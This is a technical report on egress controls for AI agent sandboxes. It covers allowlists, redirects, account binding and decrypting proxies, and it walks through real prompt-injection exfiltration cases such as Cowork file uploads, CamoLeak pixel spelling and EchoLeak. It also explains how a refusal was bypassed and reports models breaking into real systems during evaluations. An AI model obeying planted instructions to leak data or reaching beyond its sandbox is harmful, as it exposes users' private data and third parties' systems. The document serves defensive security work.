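A sandbox can also fail because it is misconfigured or because its software applies the settings incorrectly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records a flaw in the runtime underlying Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network restriction, so programs could make outside connections. This could expose users who left the list empty to block all traffic.

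Version 0.0.16 of the runtime fixed the flaw. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher named Guan complained that the public vulnerability record named the runtime library and not Claude Code, and that Claude Code users received no warning. He said users were exposed from 20 October to 26 November 2025. The complaint seems fair, since most people who use a coding agent don't know which library supplies its sandbox.

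The runtime now refuses to start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid, and starts with the network blocked if the default file is missing. Claude Code's default is riskier. If its built-in sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, and has good reason to, because an agent may appear to work normally without a sandbox.

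On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell also relies on a separate networking component to enforce the network policy that serves as its outer barrier. NVIDIA tells operators to verify that the component enforces the policy.

The most serious published failures came from tests of AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, they obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations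 that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic found these incidents in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January in another of the same partner's environments that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly, but that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

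Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to run such tests without internet access by default and to permit only a connection to the model's own service. Partners must also verify the configuration before every test. When Anthropic checked its own recent tests, it found further misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A correctly configured sandbox can still have software flaws, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment.

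Sandbox tests have to run inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to have Claude run the test commands, because commands typed at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The tests should also include connections that ought to fail, such as a direct connection to an unlisted server, because downloading a page from an approved host shows only that the proxy works, not whether a program can bypass it. With an empty allowlist, trying that direct connection could have exposed the 2025 flaw.

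## Allowlists of destinations: how they match and what they stopped in tests

An allowlist denies by default, so the proxy refuses even servers the defender has never heard of. A blocklist would miss those, and an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. How well an allowlist protects depends on what counts as a match and how many destinations it contains.

### How an entry matches a host

The simplest entry is an exact host name. Many services use several host names, so most products also accept wildcards, but their matching rules differ. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, `docs.example` matches only that host, `*.docs.example` matches its subdomains but not the host itself, and `**.docs.example` matches both, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a plain `docs.example` also matches every subdomain, according to GitHub. An administrator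 who copies a list from Codex to Copilot may therefore allow subdomains that Codex blocked.

Wildcards are risky when strangers can get names under the same domain. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to reach one storage folder at Amazon and lists `*.amazonaws.com`. That entry also matches storage rented by any other Amazon customer, including an attacker. Listing the exact name of the developer's folder would avoid this. Codex and Claude Code let users deny hosts that a wildcard would otherwise allow, but users can't list every account an attacker might open.

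The matching software has to compare names from the right-hand end, because whoever owns a domain can put anything to the left of it. `docs.example.attacker.test` belongs to the owner of `attacker.test`, even though it starts with a trusted name. Models are bad at noticing this. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) told an agent to send a secret only to one trusted host, then showed it pages that directed the secret to look-alike hosts. GPT-4o sent it to one look-alike in 40% of runs and to another in 70%. The smaller GPT-4o mini sent it in every run for both look-alikes. A correctly written string comparison would have blocked all of these requests.

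An entry can also specify a port, the number that selects one service on a machine. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443, but `github.com` also accepts ssh connections on port 22, which carry git traffic that a web proxy can't interpret. Limiting entries to port 443 usually causes few problems. Anthropic says its Claude Science application makes almost all its connections on that port, though a company's internal package mirror may need 8443. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, an entry without a protocol allows both encrypted and unencrypted web traffic, and GitHub's *Network Permissions* shows how a prefix limits the entry to one of them.

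When a program opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, it gives the proxy a host name and usually gives the server a name again when encryption starts. These names can differ, so the proxy has to decide which to trust. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a test system for coding agents, uses a proxy that refuses the connection if they differ. Because one machine may serve many sites, the encrypted request inside the connection can still specify another site, and only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can check that. The paper's conclusion that an allowed name cannot hide another destination is therefore a little too strong.

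### Combining lists and changing them mid-task

An organisation, a project and a single request may each have their own allowlist. OpenAI's hosted shell runs a model's commands in containers on OpenAI's machines. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, a developer can choose a narrower set of hosts than the organisation's list for each request, and a request that names a host outside that list fails. A mistake in one application therefore can't give the model access to a host that the administrator never approved.

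GitHub instead combines the organisation's and repository's lists. A repository can't remove the organisation's entries, but by default its administrators can add their own. This suits teams with different needs, though each additional list can allow more destinations. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April an option for owners to forbid repository entries.

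Agents often need a host that nobody anticipated, and Claude Code normally asks the user whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (version of 26 May 2026) notes that hosts granted to a tool stay open for later use. A user who permanently approves a host to download one file therefore also approves it for every later command, including any that an attacker causes the agent to write. Codex can refer a blocked network request to the user or to a reviewing model, which checks for signs of data theft, among other things.

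Copilot's cloud agent works unattended, so when it sends a request to a host that isn't on the allowlist, GitHub blocks the request and adds a warning to the pull request, the proposed change that a person reviews. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that made the request. The block may make the agent's work worse, but the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the reviewer can decide later whether to allow the host.

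A connection to a host may stay open after the host is removed from the allowlist. The system in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, closes every existing connection before a new policy takes effect and checks each later request against that policy. Anthropic says existing sessions in Claude Code on the web follow a changed network setting within about a minute.

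### Redirects

A server can answer a request with a redirect, a reply that gives the program another address to fetch. Websites use redirects when pages move, and some have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in its URL. If an approved site has one, an attacker can have the agent request that page with a target address that points to the attacker's server and contains a secret. The agent's first request goes to the approved site, and its second, which follows the redirect, sends the secret to the attacker.

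Each hop therefore needs its own check. An egress proxy normally provides this when the program following the redirect runs inside the sandbox, because reaching a different host requires a new connection through the proxy. Tools that fetch pages from outside the sandbox are riskier, because the harness may check only the URL the model wrote and then pass it to a library that follows redirects automatically, leaving later addresses unchecked. Such a tool should stop at each redirect and continue only if the new host is on the list.

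The proxy also can't detect connections that an approved server makes to other sites. Some services fetch outside pages on request, and OpenAI advises developers to be cautious about approving them.

### Default settings

Many users never change the default allowlist, so its contents matter. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* covers the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's machines, and Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* covers sandboxes that developers create for their own agents. The table shows what an agent's commands can reach by default in each.

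| Product | Date of documentation | Default network access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | 26 May 2026 | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | 9 May 2026 | Off, after a setup phase with full access |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | 30 May 2026 | Off |
| Claude Code on the web | 22 November 2026 | Preset list |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | 25 August 2026 | Preset list |
| Anthropic cloud sandboxes created through the API | 24 November 2026 | Open |

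The open default is the hardest to justify, because Anthropic limits network access by default for sandboxes created through Claude Studio. A developer who uses the API and doesn't change the network setting gets less protection.

Turning network access off by default protects users only until someone needs the network. On a user's own computer, Codex has one setting that turns network access on and another that limits that access to an allowlist. A user who changes only the first gives every approved command unrestricted network access. In the cloud version, the user can start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset called "Common dependencies" or allow all domains. The preset contains about 70 domains, including `google.com`, `azure.com` and `github.com`.

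Anthropic's preset is also broad, covering package registries, three large code hosts and much of the cloud industry, with wildcards for `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`. GitHub operations use a separate proxy and connectors to outside services run through Anthropic's servers, so neither goes through the list. Storing a key for a service also generally allows traffic to that service's host, even if the list would otherwise block it.

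GitHub's recommended list covers package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply test browsers. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub. By default, the choice to keep the firewall on is made separately for each repository, and users could already switch it off in July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

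### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues tested an allowlist and several other defences in February 2026, using the link-preview attack described earlier. Their agent ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a local machine. In every run, the user asked it to summarise a web page. The model's context already contained a made-up secret, and planted text on the page told the model to send the secret to the researchers' server. They counted a leak whenever a request reached that server, whatever the model told the user.

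The researchers put the instruction in four places: the page's title, its description, its body and the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the final answer gave no sign of the contact, so checking the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs on harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests. Redirects on the way to the page made almost no difference, with leaks in 213 of 240 redirected runs and 210 of 240 direct visits.

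#### Splitting the secret

In half of the runs, the page told the model to split the secret into four fragments and send each in a separate request. A filter that looks for a complete key in a single request would miss the fragments, which the attacker can join afterwards.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The results for the individual configurations add up to 238 leaks in 240 runs when the model sent the secret in one piece and 185 in 240 when it had to split it. The largest drop came when the instruction was in the page's description. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra request gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

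Even 185 probably overstates how often the attacker would get the whole secret, because one request was enough for a run to count. The researchers define a completion rate for runs in which all the fragments arrive, but don't report it. In their worked example, four fragments of four characters cover only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

The reported figures for how visible the split secret was are also unreliable. Leak@k is the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears among the first *k* requests. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, since the first three requests include the first one. But the figures for split secrets are 0.263 for Leak@1 and 0.158 for Leak@3, so at least one of them must be wrong or measure something else. The claim that splitting cuts single-request leakage by 73% depends on the Leak@1 figure, so it needs checking against the original data.

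#### Comparing the defences

Lan and colleagues compared the defences in the simplest configuration, with the instruction in the page's body, a direct visit and the secret in one piece. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs that leaked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt | 20 of 30 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 17 of 30 | 0.567 |
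| Domain allowlist | 0 of 30 | 0.000 |

The hardened prompt told the model never to follow instructions from web content. The delimiters were tags around the page's text, with a note that everything inside was untrusted data. Using both stopped three more attacks than the prompt alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the allowlist, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every request.

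Two filters on the content of requests also let nothing through, as did a defence that the researchers call redirect detection. Redirect detection blocks numerical addresses, certain domain endings and paths that contain words such as "steal" or "collect", but it doesn't follow redirects. The researchers' example attack used the path `/collect`, so this defence may have worked only because of that name, which a real attacker could change.

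### What the allowlist result means

The 88% leak rate is weak evidence about current agents because Qwen2.5-7B was small and old by 2026, the secret was already in its context, and the developer's instructions covered only how to call tools. Rahman and Kim tested the same model in a different set-up, where it leaked in 10% of runs with plainly worded attacks and 62.5% with attacks disguised as routine technical steps. Injection tests on newer models mostly suggest that stronger models are less vulnerable, although Lan and colleagues argue that they might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably.

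The allowlist result depends much less on the model, but the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The list contained only three servers belonging to a fictional company and `example.com`. The zero therefore shows that the enforcement worked, but not that a list of 70 domains is safe, since an attacker can open an account on many of those services.

The experiment also avoided a trade-off between blocking the attack at the start and giving the user a summary. The list evidently didn't apply to the preview, since the model tried to follow the malicious page's instructions and so must have received the page. If the same four entries had governed all traffic, the agent could not have read the page at all.

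Rahman and Kim also report zero leaks with an allowlist, which they say is true by construction. The check does not depend on the content, so encoding or splitting a secret does not evade it. By comparison, an agent using SecAlign, a published defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, leaked in 32.5% of runs with the disguised attacks. Rahman and Kim add that an allowlist works this well only if the legitimate destinations form a closed set, and they did not measure how often that is the case.

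### The cost of a narrow list

Some agents can work with very few destinations. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce and needs only two domains. A general coding agent is harder to restrict. OpenAI's example of installing two Python packages and reading release pages lists three hosts, for the package index, the package files and GitHub. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error", and offers its preset to save users that work.

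In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how often an allowlist interferes with an agent's work. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, behind a broad list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. The benchmark's own solutions needed outside hosts for 36 of the tasks. Those solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list.

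The missing domains alone made only one task impossible, which involved counting the tokens in a dataset. For every other missing domain, an approved one offered an equivalent file. For example, an agent that couldn't reach the usual archive for the statistical language R could get the same packages from an approved registry.

Agents didn't always find these alternatives quickly. In 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records, the network rules blocked at least one request, and those trials averaged 10.5 blocked requests each. In two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, mostly because the agent built tools from source or looked for substitute data.

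The strictest policy reduced success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model and harness, but the allowlist can't be blamed for all of that drop because the policy also made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, average success was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% when the agent only lost administrator rights, and 65.1% when the network list, read-only files and further limits on privileges were added. A broad allowlist therefore seems to reduce task success only slightly on average, though a shorter one would presumably reduce it more.

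Users who run into a block have a reason to widen the list, and suppliers encourage them to. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tells customers who use Claude Code on the web to keep all of Anthropic's default domains and add CodeRabbit's, though it recommends exact names over wildcards. Anthropic warns that Claude Science will fail to download some research articles on a network that allows only listed hosts, because the free copies are scattered across the web. Users can add domains to the list for Claude Science's analysis code.

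An operator can avoid some of this pressure by using different lists for different stages of a task. Codex in the cloud installs dependencies with full internet access, then turns the network off before the agent starts. The environment's secrets are available during setup, so a malicious package could read them while the network is open. *Avalon-M1* describes a similar change of policy before the agent's first command, and an audit mode that records what a list would block without blocking it. An operator can use this record to build a list of the destinations a task needs, provided no attack occurs while the list is not enforced.

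Operators can also serve packages from inside the boundary. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can send package requests to internal mirrors or to fixed snapshots of a registry. An agent can then install ordinary packages without contacting the public registry, so the operator can leave that registry off the allowlist. The mirrors need maintenance, and some traffic in Beam's system still goes to outside services.

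## Leaks through approved hosts

An allowlist names servers, but a single server may hold accounts for millions of unrelated customers. When an agent uploads a file to a shared service, a key, a path or a form number inside the request determines which customer receives it. A proxy that checks only the host name doesn't check any of these. An attacker can therefore open an account on an approved service and get the agent to send data to it. Replacing wildcards with exact names doesn't help, because the attacker uses a host that the operator meant to approve.

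### The first report, October 2025

Anthropic's chat assistant can run programs in a sandbox called the code interpreter, and in 2025 Anthropic let those programs make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited the requests to a short list of domains. According to SecurityWeek, network access was on by default on certain plans.

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that the first entry on that list was `api.anthropic.com`, the server through which other programs use Claude. Customers can also store files there through the Files API, which puts each file in the account whose key is sent with the upload.

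Rehberger planted instructions in a document and, acting as the victim, asked Claude to analyse it. Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it to a file and uploaded the file to the attacker's account with a key from the document. The Files API accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could have the agent upload several. Sending one file of that size through DNS would take more than 200,000 lookups.

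The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused it for some time and treated the key in the planted text as suspicious. He got past the refusals by mixing harmless code into the instructions.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour because it classed the problem as a model safety issue, which its programme for security flaws did not cover. Five days later it said that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. In its documentation, Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

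### Claude Cowork

The flaw was still unfixed in January 2026, when Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads and edits files in folders the user selects. Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine that could reach only a few domains, including Anthropic's API. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Rehberger's method also worked in Cowork.

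In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents. The user also uploads a Word file found online that appears to be a "skill", a set of written instructions that teaches Claude a type of task. The file also contains instructions in white one-point type on a white background, with almost no space between the lines, so a person reading the document would not see them.

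The user then asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill. Claude reads the hidden text, picks the largest file it can find and runs a curl command that uploads it to Anthropic's API using the attacker's key. The proxy lets the request through because the host is on the allowlist, and Cowork never asks the user for approval. The stolen file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

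This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injection, in a scenario where a developer building an AI tool uploads a malicious integration guide. Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker's account. PromptArmor doesn't give success rates, so the tests show that the leak was possible with both models but not how often it would happen.

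Anthropic had warned users about Cowork's risks and told them to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor quotes Willison's view that such advice is unfair to people who don't program. His objection is strong here because the user would have had to recognise someone else's key inside a curl command. Willison (2026) linked to the findings on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that, by 16 January, Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine and how it worked with the API.

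#### Anthropic's fix

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explained the failure in May. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a host makes every function on that host available to an attacker. Approving `api.anthropic.com` had therefore allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a second proxy that decrypts traffic to the API. It forwards only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other web addresses, since a misdirected agent could use such a fetch to send data out. Anthropic put the check on the user's side because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program.

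Anthropic adds that the model's own defences could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. That seems too strong, because Claude often refused Rehberger's version after noticing the key. But developers also put keys in code for legitimate reasons, so the presence of a key is a poor basis for blocking an upload.

The security company Pluto Security later reverse-engineered Cowork. *Inside Claude Cowork*, its report, confirms that the proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API, but found that it leaves connections to GitHub and the Python and npm package registries encrypted. Cowork checks only the names of those hosts, so the proxy cannot distinguish the user's GitHub account from an attacker's. Pluto did not demonstrate a leak through any of them.

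The two accounts also disagree about where the decrypting proxy runs. Anthropic places it inside the virtual machine, and Pluto places it on the host computer. The location matters because an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine could tamper with a proxy inside it.

### A request-logging site on a default list

In the 2025 attack on Google's Antigravity, the second agent's browser had its own allowlist, which should have stopped it from opening a malicious site. But PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the default list included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and read every request made to it. Developers use such sites to check what their programs send, which may be why Google included it.

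The agent put the stolen credentials and code in the web address, so a rule that allowed browsing but blocked uploads would not have stopped the leak.

Google's response was a warning about possible data theft, shown when a user first opens Antigravity. PromptArmor did not report the flaw privately before publishing because Google had already said it knew of the risk. PromptArmor reports no fix. Removing the allowlist entry would have closed this route with little disruption, as few tasks need a public request log. PromptArmor says it also found three ways to steal data without using the browser. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) describes another leak from Antigravity, through images displayed in the chat.

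### Public repositories as the drop point

GitHub is on many allowlists because coding agents fetch and publish code there. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which the agent published private data under the user's own account, whereas in the cases above the data went to a place the attacker had set up.

The user in this demonstration had one public repository and several private ones, and had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official tool server. The attacker filed a bug report on the public repository and planted instructions in it. When the user asked Claude to look at the open reports, the model, Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's strongest, read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary, plans to move to South America and the names of private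 projects.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server, because the user had the right to make every request. The harm came from combining two ordinary actions, reading a private repository and then writing to a public one.

Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. An agent that has opened the public repository then can't read a private one, which would have stopped this attack. But the rule also blocks legitimate work that spans repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it. For that work, the user could give the agent a credential that covers only the private repositories involved.

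### Images fetched through a trusted relay

An approved service that fetches other web addresses on request can relay data even to an attacker who has no account on it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. An outsider sent an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot read the email along with other material and included an image in its answer. The image's address contained the confidential data, and the employee's browser would automatically request that address to display the image.

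Microsoft had anticipated this. Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the servers the browser may load material from, and the attacker's server was not on the list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that creates previews of web pages and would fetch any address given to it. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker.

The company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral also mention a change to Copilot that strips embedded images and certain links from incoming material.

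A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported a similar relay in the enterprise version of the same assistant. The assistant's policy allowed `*.bing.com`, the domain of Microsoft's search engine, whose search-by-image feature fetches any image address it receives. The attack required the victim to click a link. Copilot then searched their mailbox and displayed an image whose address contained an email's title. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible channel for data theft.

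#### A relay with signed addresses

GitHub had more carefully protected its own relay, a service called Camo that it uses to display outside images. GitHub's policy lets pages load images only from its own domains, and Camo fetches an image only if the address carries a cryptographic signature from GitHub. An agent can't produce that signature, so it can't put stolen data in an address and have Camo fetch it.

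Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got around this in GitHub Copilot Chat. He had GitHub sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol in advance, then put them all in a hidden comment on a pull request. The comment told Copilot to spell out private text as a row of these images, each a single transparent pixel. The requests reached the researcher's server in order, so he could read the text. He used this method to obtain the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project, and also had Copilot search the victim's code for Amazon cloud keys.

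Each address was fixed and validly signed, so checking addresses one at a time would not have caught the leak. Copilot leaked the information through which addresses it loaded and in what order. GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists coverage of the public disclosure on 8 October.

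### Binding the account as well as the host

The most direct defense against the Cowork attack is to control which account the agent uses on an approved host. An operator can enforce this at the proxy or ask the service to enforce it.

Decrypting the traffic isn't enough by itself. If Cowork's original proxy had decrypted PromptArmor's upload and forwarded it with its key unchanged, the file would still have ended up in the attacker's account. The request went to an approved host, used a documented feature and carried a valid key. Only the key, which was the attacker's, distinguished it from an upload the user might have wanted. A proxy that adds the user's key only when a request has none would also fail, because the attacker's request already has one.

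The proxy therefore has to replace any credential that comes from the sandbox with its own, or reject the request. If it replaces the attacker's key with the user's, the upload goes to the user's account, where the attacker can't read it. Rejecting the request, as Cowork now does, can also alert the operator to an attack.

In Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host computer replaces the authentication header on encrypted requests to services it has been set up for, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. An upload to Anthropic with an attacker's key in that header would therefore arrive with the user's key instead.

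The protection has two gaps. On unencrypted HTTP requests, the proxy neither adds the user's credentials nor removes those supplied by the sandbox, so operators should allow only encrypted traffic to these hosts. Docker also lets users define custom secrets for other services. For these, the proxy looks for a placeholder in particular headers and replaces it with the real key, but it leaves an attacker's key unchanged because that key doesn't match the placeholder. Custom secrets therefore keep the user's key out of the sandbox but don't prevent the agent from using an attacker's account.

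A proxy must also handle credentials everywhere a service accepts them. Some services read keys from several headers or from the URL, and cloud storage providers issue upload links that include authorization. An attacker could put such a link in the planted text, and a proxy that overwrites only one header would forward the upload request with the link's authorization intact.

A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared service. Under a tenant restriction, the operator's proxy adds a header to outgoing requests listing the permitted tenants, and the service refuses access to any others. This avoids the problem Anthropic described, because the header marks the request as coming from a restricted environment. The proxy still has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, and it must overwrite any version the agent supplies. The service also has to support the restriction on every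 route that accepts data, including its API as well as its sign-in page.

Account binding doesn't stop every leak described here. `webhook.site` needed no credential, and the relays forwarded data regardless of the attacker's account. In the Invariant Labs case, the agent was already using the right account. PromptArmor gives Google Docs as another example. Many companies approve its host for their own documents, but the same host serves Google Forms. A link to a form can contain prefilled answers, so an agent can submit data to an attacker's form by requesting a single URL.

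### Judging a candidate host

Before approving a host, an operator can ask four questions about it:

1. Can outsiders hold accounts there?
2. Does it accept free text or files, including text in an address?
3. Can anyone besides the user read what the agent sends?
4. Does it fetch or forward to other sites?

These questions are for hosts with a reputable owner. If an untrusted party runs the host, it can read every request, so the operator should not approve the host for an agent that handles private data. If the answers to the first three questions are yes for a shared service, an attacker can probably use it to collect data. A yes to the fourth is a problem even if outsiders can't have accounts. The table applies the questions to three kinds of host that coding agents commonly need.

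| Question | Package registry (npm) | Code host (GitHub) | Model API (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside accounts | Yes, free | Yes, free | Yes |
| Text or files | Published packages | Code, bug reports, comments | Prompts and uploaded files |
| Other readers | Anyone, if the package is public | Anyone, if the repository is public | Whoever holds the account |
| Forwarding | Not needed for installing packages | Yes, including outside images | Yes, if server-side fetching is on |

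PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free npm account can publish a package to the registry. A misdirected agent could therefore put private files in a package and publish it under an attacker's account. An agent that only installs public packages doesn't need to log in, so the proxy can remove all credentials from its requests, and npm will then refuse to publish anything. For private packages, the proxy can add a credential that only permits reading. Docker explains how to supply a GitHub token for private npm packages and lists permission to read packages as the minimum the token needs, so the operator should check that the token doesn't also permit publishing.

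Even download-only access to a package registry can leak a little data. npm publishes download counts, so an attacker could register many packages and have the agent spell out a secret by downloading some of them, much as the CamoLeak researcher did with images. The method would be slow and other people's downloads would add noise, but a short key might get through. An internal mirror that serves only packages the operator has selected would prevent this.

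A code host is the hardest of the three to approve safely. Binding the account keeps the agent from logging in as the attacker, but the user's own account can usually comment on a stranger's public project or create a new public repository. The operator therefore also has to limit the credential to particular repositories and restrict the path and method of each request. If the agent only has to read public code, the proxy can remove credentials from its requests, as with the registry. Even when uploads are blocked, an attacker can still use a repository to give an agent further instructions.

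A model API accepts almost any text or file, but account binding works well for it because an agent normally needs only one account to reach its model. That account's holder and the provider can see what the agent sends, but other customers can't. The operator should also turn off functions that fetch web pages or share files outside the account, as Anthropic did for server-side fetching in Cowork.

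Less visible services need the same scrutiny. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* examined a session of Anthropic's hosted agent service and found GitHub's API and `sentry.io` on the list of permitted hosts. Sentry collects error reports for software companies, and those reports can contain arbitrary text from a running program. An operator who approves `sentry.io` for crash reporting should check whether the agent could also send a report to another customer's project.

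## Rules on the request: method, path and content

Cowork's second proxy could reject an attacker's key because it decrypted each request and read the key. Most rules about what an agent may do on an approved host also require decryption, because the path, credentials and uploaded data are all encrypted.

### What a proxy can read without decrypting

HTTPS encrypts requests using the TLS protocol. A proxy that doesn't decrypt them can still record the server name the program asked for, the address it connected to, and the amount and timing of the data. It can usually also read the server name indication (SNI), a copy of the name that the program sends as encryption starts.

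The encrypted request includes the site's name again in its Host header. A server that hosts many sites uses the SNI to choose which certificate to present and the Host header to choose which site to serve. The program making the request sets both, and Microsoft shows in a technical post that curl can send a different name in each. According to Deflect's *Troubleshooting SNI and 421 Misdirected Request*, not every server requires the two to match, and the Host header generally takes precedence.

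Domain fronting exploits this difference. Suppose an approved site and an attacker's site use the same content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver many customers' websites. A misdirected agent requests a connection to the approved site, and the proxy allows it. The Host header sent inside that connection names the attacker's site, so the content delivery network forwards the request there.

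Some networks refuse such requests. Cloudflare, for example, returns an error when the names differ (*Error 1013*). But an allowlist may include hosts on less strict networks. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use domain fronting to reach unlisted hosts, because the proxy by default relies on the name the program supplies. For stronger guarantees, it recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

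### TLS termination step by step

A server proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for who controls a domain name. Each program has a trust store, a list of the CAs it accepts. A proxy can't get a public CA to sign a certificate for someone else's site, so the operator creates a private CA and adds it to the sandbox's trust store.

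In OpenShell, a request for `https://docs.example/install` then proceeds as follows:

1. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell creates a CA for that sandbox alone and sets environment variables that make curl, git and other common programs trust it.
2. Curl asks to connect to `docs.example`. The proxy approves the host and recognises the start of TLS from the first bytes.
3. The proxy presents a certificate for `docs.example` signed by the sandbox's CA. Curl accepts it and sets up an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy.
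4. The proxy decrypts the request and applies its rules.
5. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection, and returns the reply over the first.

Curl can no longer check the real server's certificate, so the proxy has to do it. The CA's private key also needs protection, because anyone who holds it can impersonate any site to programs that trust the CA. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a system that creates a separate, short-lived CA for each sandbox and keeps its key in a process outside the sandbox. A stolen key would work against only one sandbox.

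### Rules on methods, paths and operations

After the proxy decrypts a request, it can compare the host named inside with the one it approved. NVIDIA says OpenShell makes this comparison, which stops domain fronting, for every HTTP request it decrypts, even if the operator has written no other rules.

The operator can also restrict the method. OpenShell's "read-only" preset allows GET and HEAD, which fetch data, and OPTIONS, which is used to find out what a server supports. "Read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and "full" allows everything, including DELETE. OpenAI says Codex in the cloud also has an option to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

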